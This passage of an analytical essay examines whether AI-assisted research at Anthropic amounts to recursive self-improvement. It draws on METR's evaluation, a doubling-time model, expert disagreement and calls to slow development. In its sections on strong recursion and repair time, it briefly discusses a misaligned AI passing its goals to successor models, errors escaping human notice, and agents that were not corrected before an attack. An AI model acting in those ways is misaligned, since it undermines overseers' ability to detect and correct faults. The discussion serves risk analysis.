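| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

If *r* is 0.5, better AI still speeds up research, but the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them. If *r* is 1.2, the AI improves faster than the problems get harder, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years.

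The calculation holds the computing power for experiments fixed and assumes that *r* never changes. If companies keep buying chips, progress will be faster than the table shows. If good ideas run out, as Thorstad expects, *r* will fall, and growth that started explosive could slow after a few doublings.

Nobody can infer *r* from METR's figure of 1.9, because Anthropic doesn't yet meet the model's first condition. People still do a large part of the research, and the company keeps adding computing power. Whatever *r* is, research speeds up when useful AI assistants first arrive, just as it would if a company hired many good engineers. That acceleration will continue if *r* is 1.2, but if *r* is 0.5 it will fade as the remaining problems get harder, unless other inputs grow faster. One year of faster progress is consistent with both, so the next few years will be better evidence about *r*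 than the doubling.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the feedback loop can sustain itself yet. The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also lean toward doubt, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more inclined to think the loop could sustain itself.

METR's findings partly support the second side. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details, and it isn't confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can check this part of METR's work less than most of the rest.

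Both judgements could be correct. A loop is self-sustaining if progress would keep its pace without people adding chips or staff. Progress that isn't self-sustaining can still speed up for as long as people keep adding them. METR looked at a company that is adding both, and asked whether anything would hinder progress during the next year.

Cotra explains why even the present rate of progress may be hard to maintain. Before AI contributed much, hiring and new chips roughly made up for the growing difficulty of research. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. If Anthropic continues at twice its old speed for several years without adding chips faster, that would be fairly good evidence that better AI is supplying the additional research.

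Cotra also offers what she calls a naive extrapolation. It implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research further. Thezvi similarly writes that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But nobody knows whether the acceleration compounds. An extrapolation that assumes it does can show what is at stake, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

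People who build AI disagree about this too. In a study published in 2026, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more unreleased work, but they are also surrounded by people who expect it to succeed, so it isn't obvious whose judgement is better. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, so they are better evidence of what researchers feared than of what has happened since.

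### Weak and strong recursion

Some of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for two things. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion, in which AI helps make better AI, from strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds its successor alone. The distinction is useful, though Ball isn't a neutral judge of how dangerous either kind is, because his employer sells AI and wants to automate research.

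Whether METR found recursive self-improvement at Anthropic depends on the definition. METR found weak recursion, in which researchers choose what to work on, use AI to do the work faster, and then use the better models that result to help with the next round. This is recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. It isn't under the definition in The Indian Express, which requires an AI to design and develop its own successor without any human intervention.

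Weak recursion, like the services in Drexler's account, doesn't involve a unified agent or a long-term goal. If it can double the speed of AI progress, AI can become capable quickly without anyone building a seed AI.

Strong recursion would be more dangerous because people would have fewer chances to notice a fault. At present, a researcher who reads the results of an experiment may see that a model is misbehaving. If AI designed and ran the experiment, judged the result and trained the next model, an error could pass from one generation to the next without a person seeing it. Salib accepts that a misaligned AI could also pass on its own goals if it had learned how to.

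Even strong recursive self-improvement wouldn't require an AI to have a long-term goal. An AI could spend months building a better model and hand it over without having any goal for what the new model does afterward.

According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. That is possible, but the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate, so progress may be fast while AI takes over coding and slow down when only the choice of research direction is left. METR's evidence makes strong recursion more plausible than a year earlier,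 but doesn't show that it is close.

### Would steady progress be enough?

Noah Smith, an economist who writes a newsletter, argued in November 2026 that the debate gives the intelligence explosion too much importance. Steady progress would also produce superhuman AI, so ruling out an explosion doesn't show that such AI won't arrive.

The table above supports him. If superhuman AI is four doublings away, constant doublings would produce it in four years, and accelerating ones with *r* at 1.2 would produce it in 3.3 years. People who had prepared only for the explosion would be wrong by about eight months. Recent history also supports him, because METR's time horizons were already growing quickly before the acceleration at Anthropic.

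But steady progress may itself depend on feedback, so feedback could matter a great deal without ever causing an explosion. Thorstad's example of computer chips shows that a constant doubling time can require a growing research effort, and companies can't increase their spending on AI quickly forever. When that growth slows, progress will slow too unless something else makes up for it, and AI that does research is the most obvious candidate. If *r* were only 0.5 and nobody added any other input, progress would slow even with this feedback. The first four doublings would take more than seven years and the next four would take 29.

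Smith's argument also concerns whether superhuman AI will arrive, and the case for a catastrophe depends partly on how much time people have to correct mistakes. Suppose a company needs nine months to find, understand and repair a serious fault in its models. If capability doubles every year, the newest model will be about 1.7 times as capable when the repair is ready as when the work began. With *r* at 1.2, it will be about 2.5 times as capable if the work begins after the fourth doubling, and more than four times as capable if it begins after the seventh, so the engineers would be repairing a kind of system that the company no longer used.

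Arguments about a takeover often rely on a sudden jump in capability for the same reason, but steady progress can also be too fast for repairs to keep up. If a repair took two years, a model that improved at a constant rate would be four times as capable by the time the repair was ready. OpenAI, for example, had weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face and still didn't correct its agents' behaviour in time.

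So Smith is right that concern about superhuman AI doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. His argument gives less support to the idea that an explosion is unimportant, because people with ten years to correct a mistake are in a much better position than people with one year.

### The calls to pace AI development

On 12 September 2026, while METR's researchers were still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it.

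Amodei's request doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If companies need a certain amount of time to find and fix faults, slower progress gives them more time, whether *r* is above or below 1. A higher *r* makes the request more urgent, because each month of delay in acting on it has worse consequences later.

When Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It finished training one new unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since he was asking every company to act, and a company that stops alone may fall behind.

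METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so capping that growth could leave most of the speed-up from AI assistance in place. Delaying the release of new models probably wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic's researchers can use a model before the public does. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours regulations that restrict the computing power companies use for research. If experiments are as important as his model implies, such a limit would slow AI-assisted researchers too, since they would have more ideas than they could test. It would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

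Any agreement to slow down also needs someone who can tell whether companies are keeping to it. Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and McCandlish cites METR's assessment, a separate project, as an example of why they are useful. METR could see unreleased models, which anyone measuring only public ones would have missed. But if companies are allowed to remove most of the evidence before publication, governments and competitors will have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without being able to check them. Thezvi repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. Letting a regulator read it in confidence would answer McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster, and would let at least one public body check METR's reasoning.
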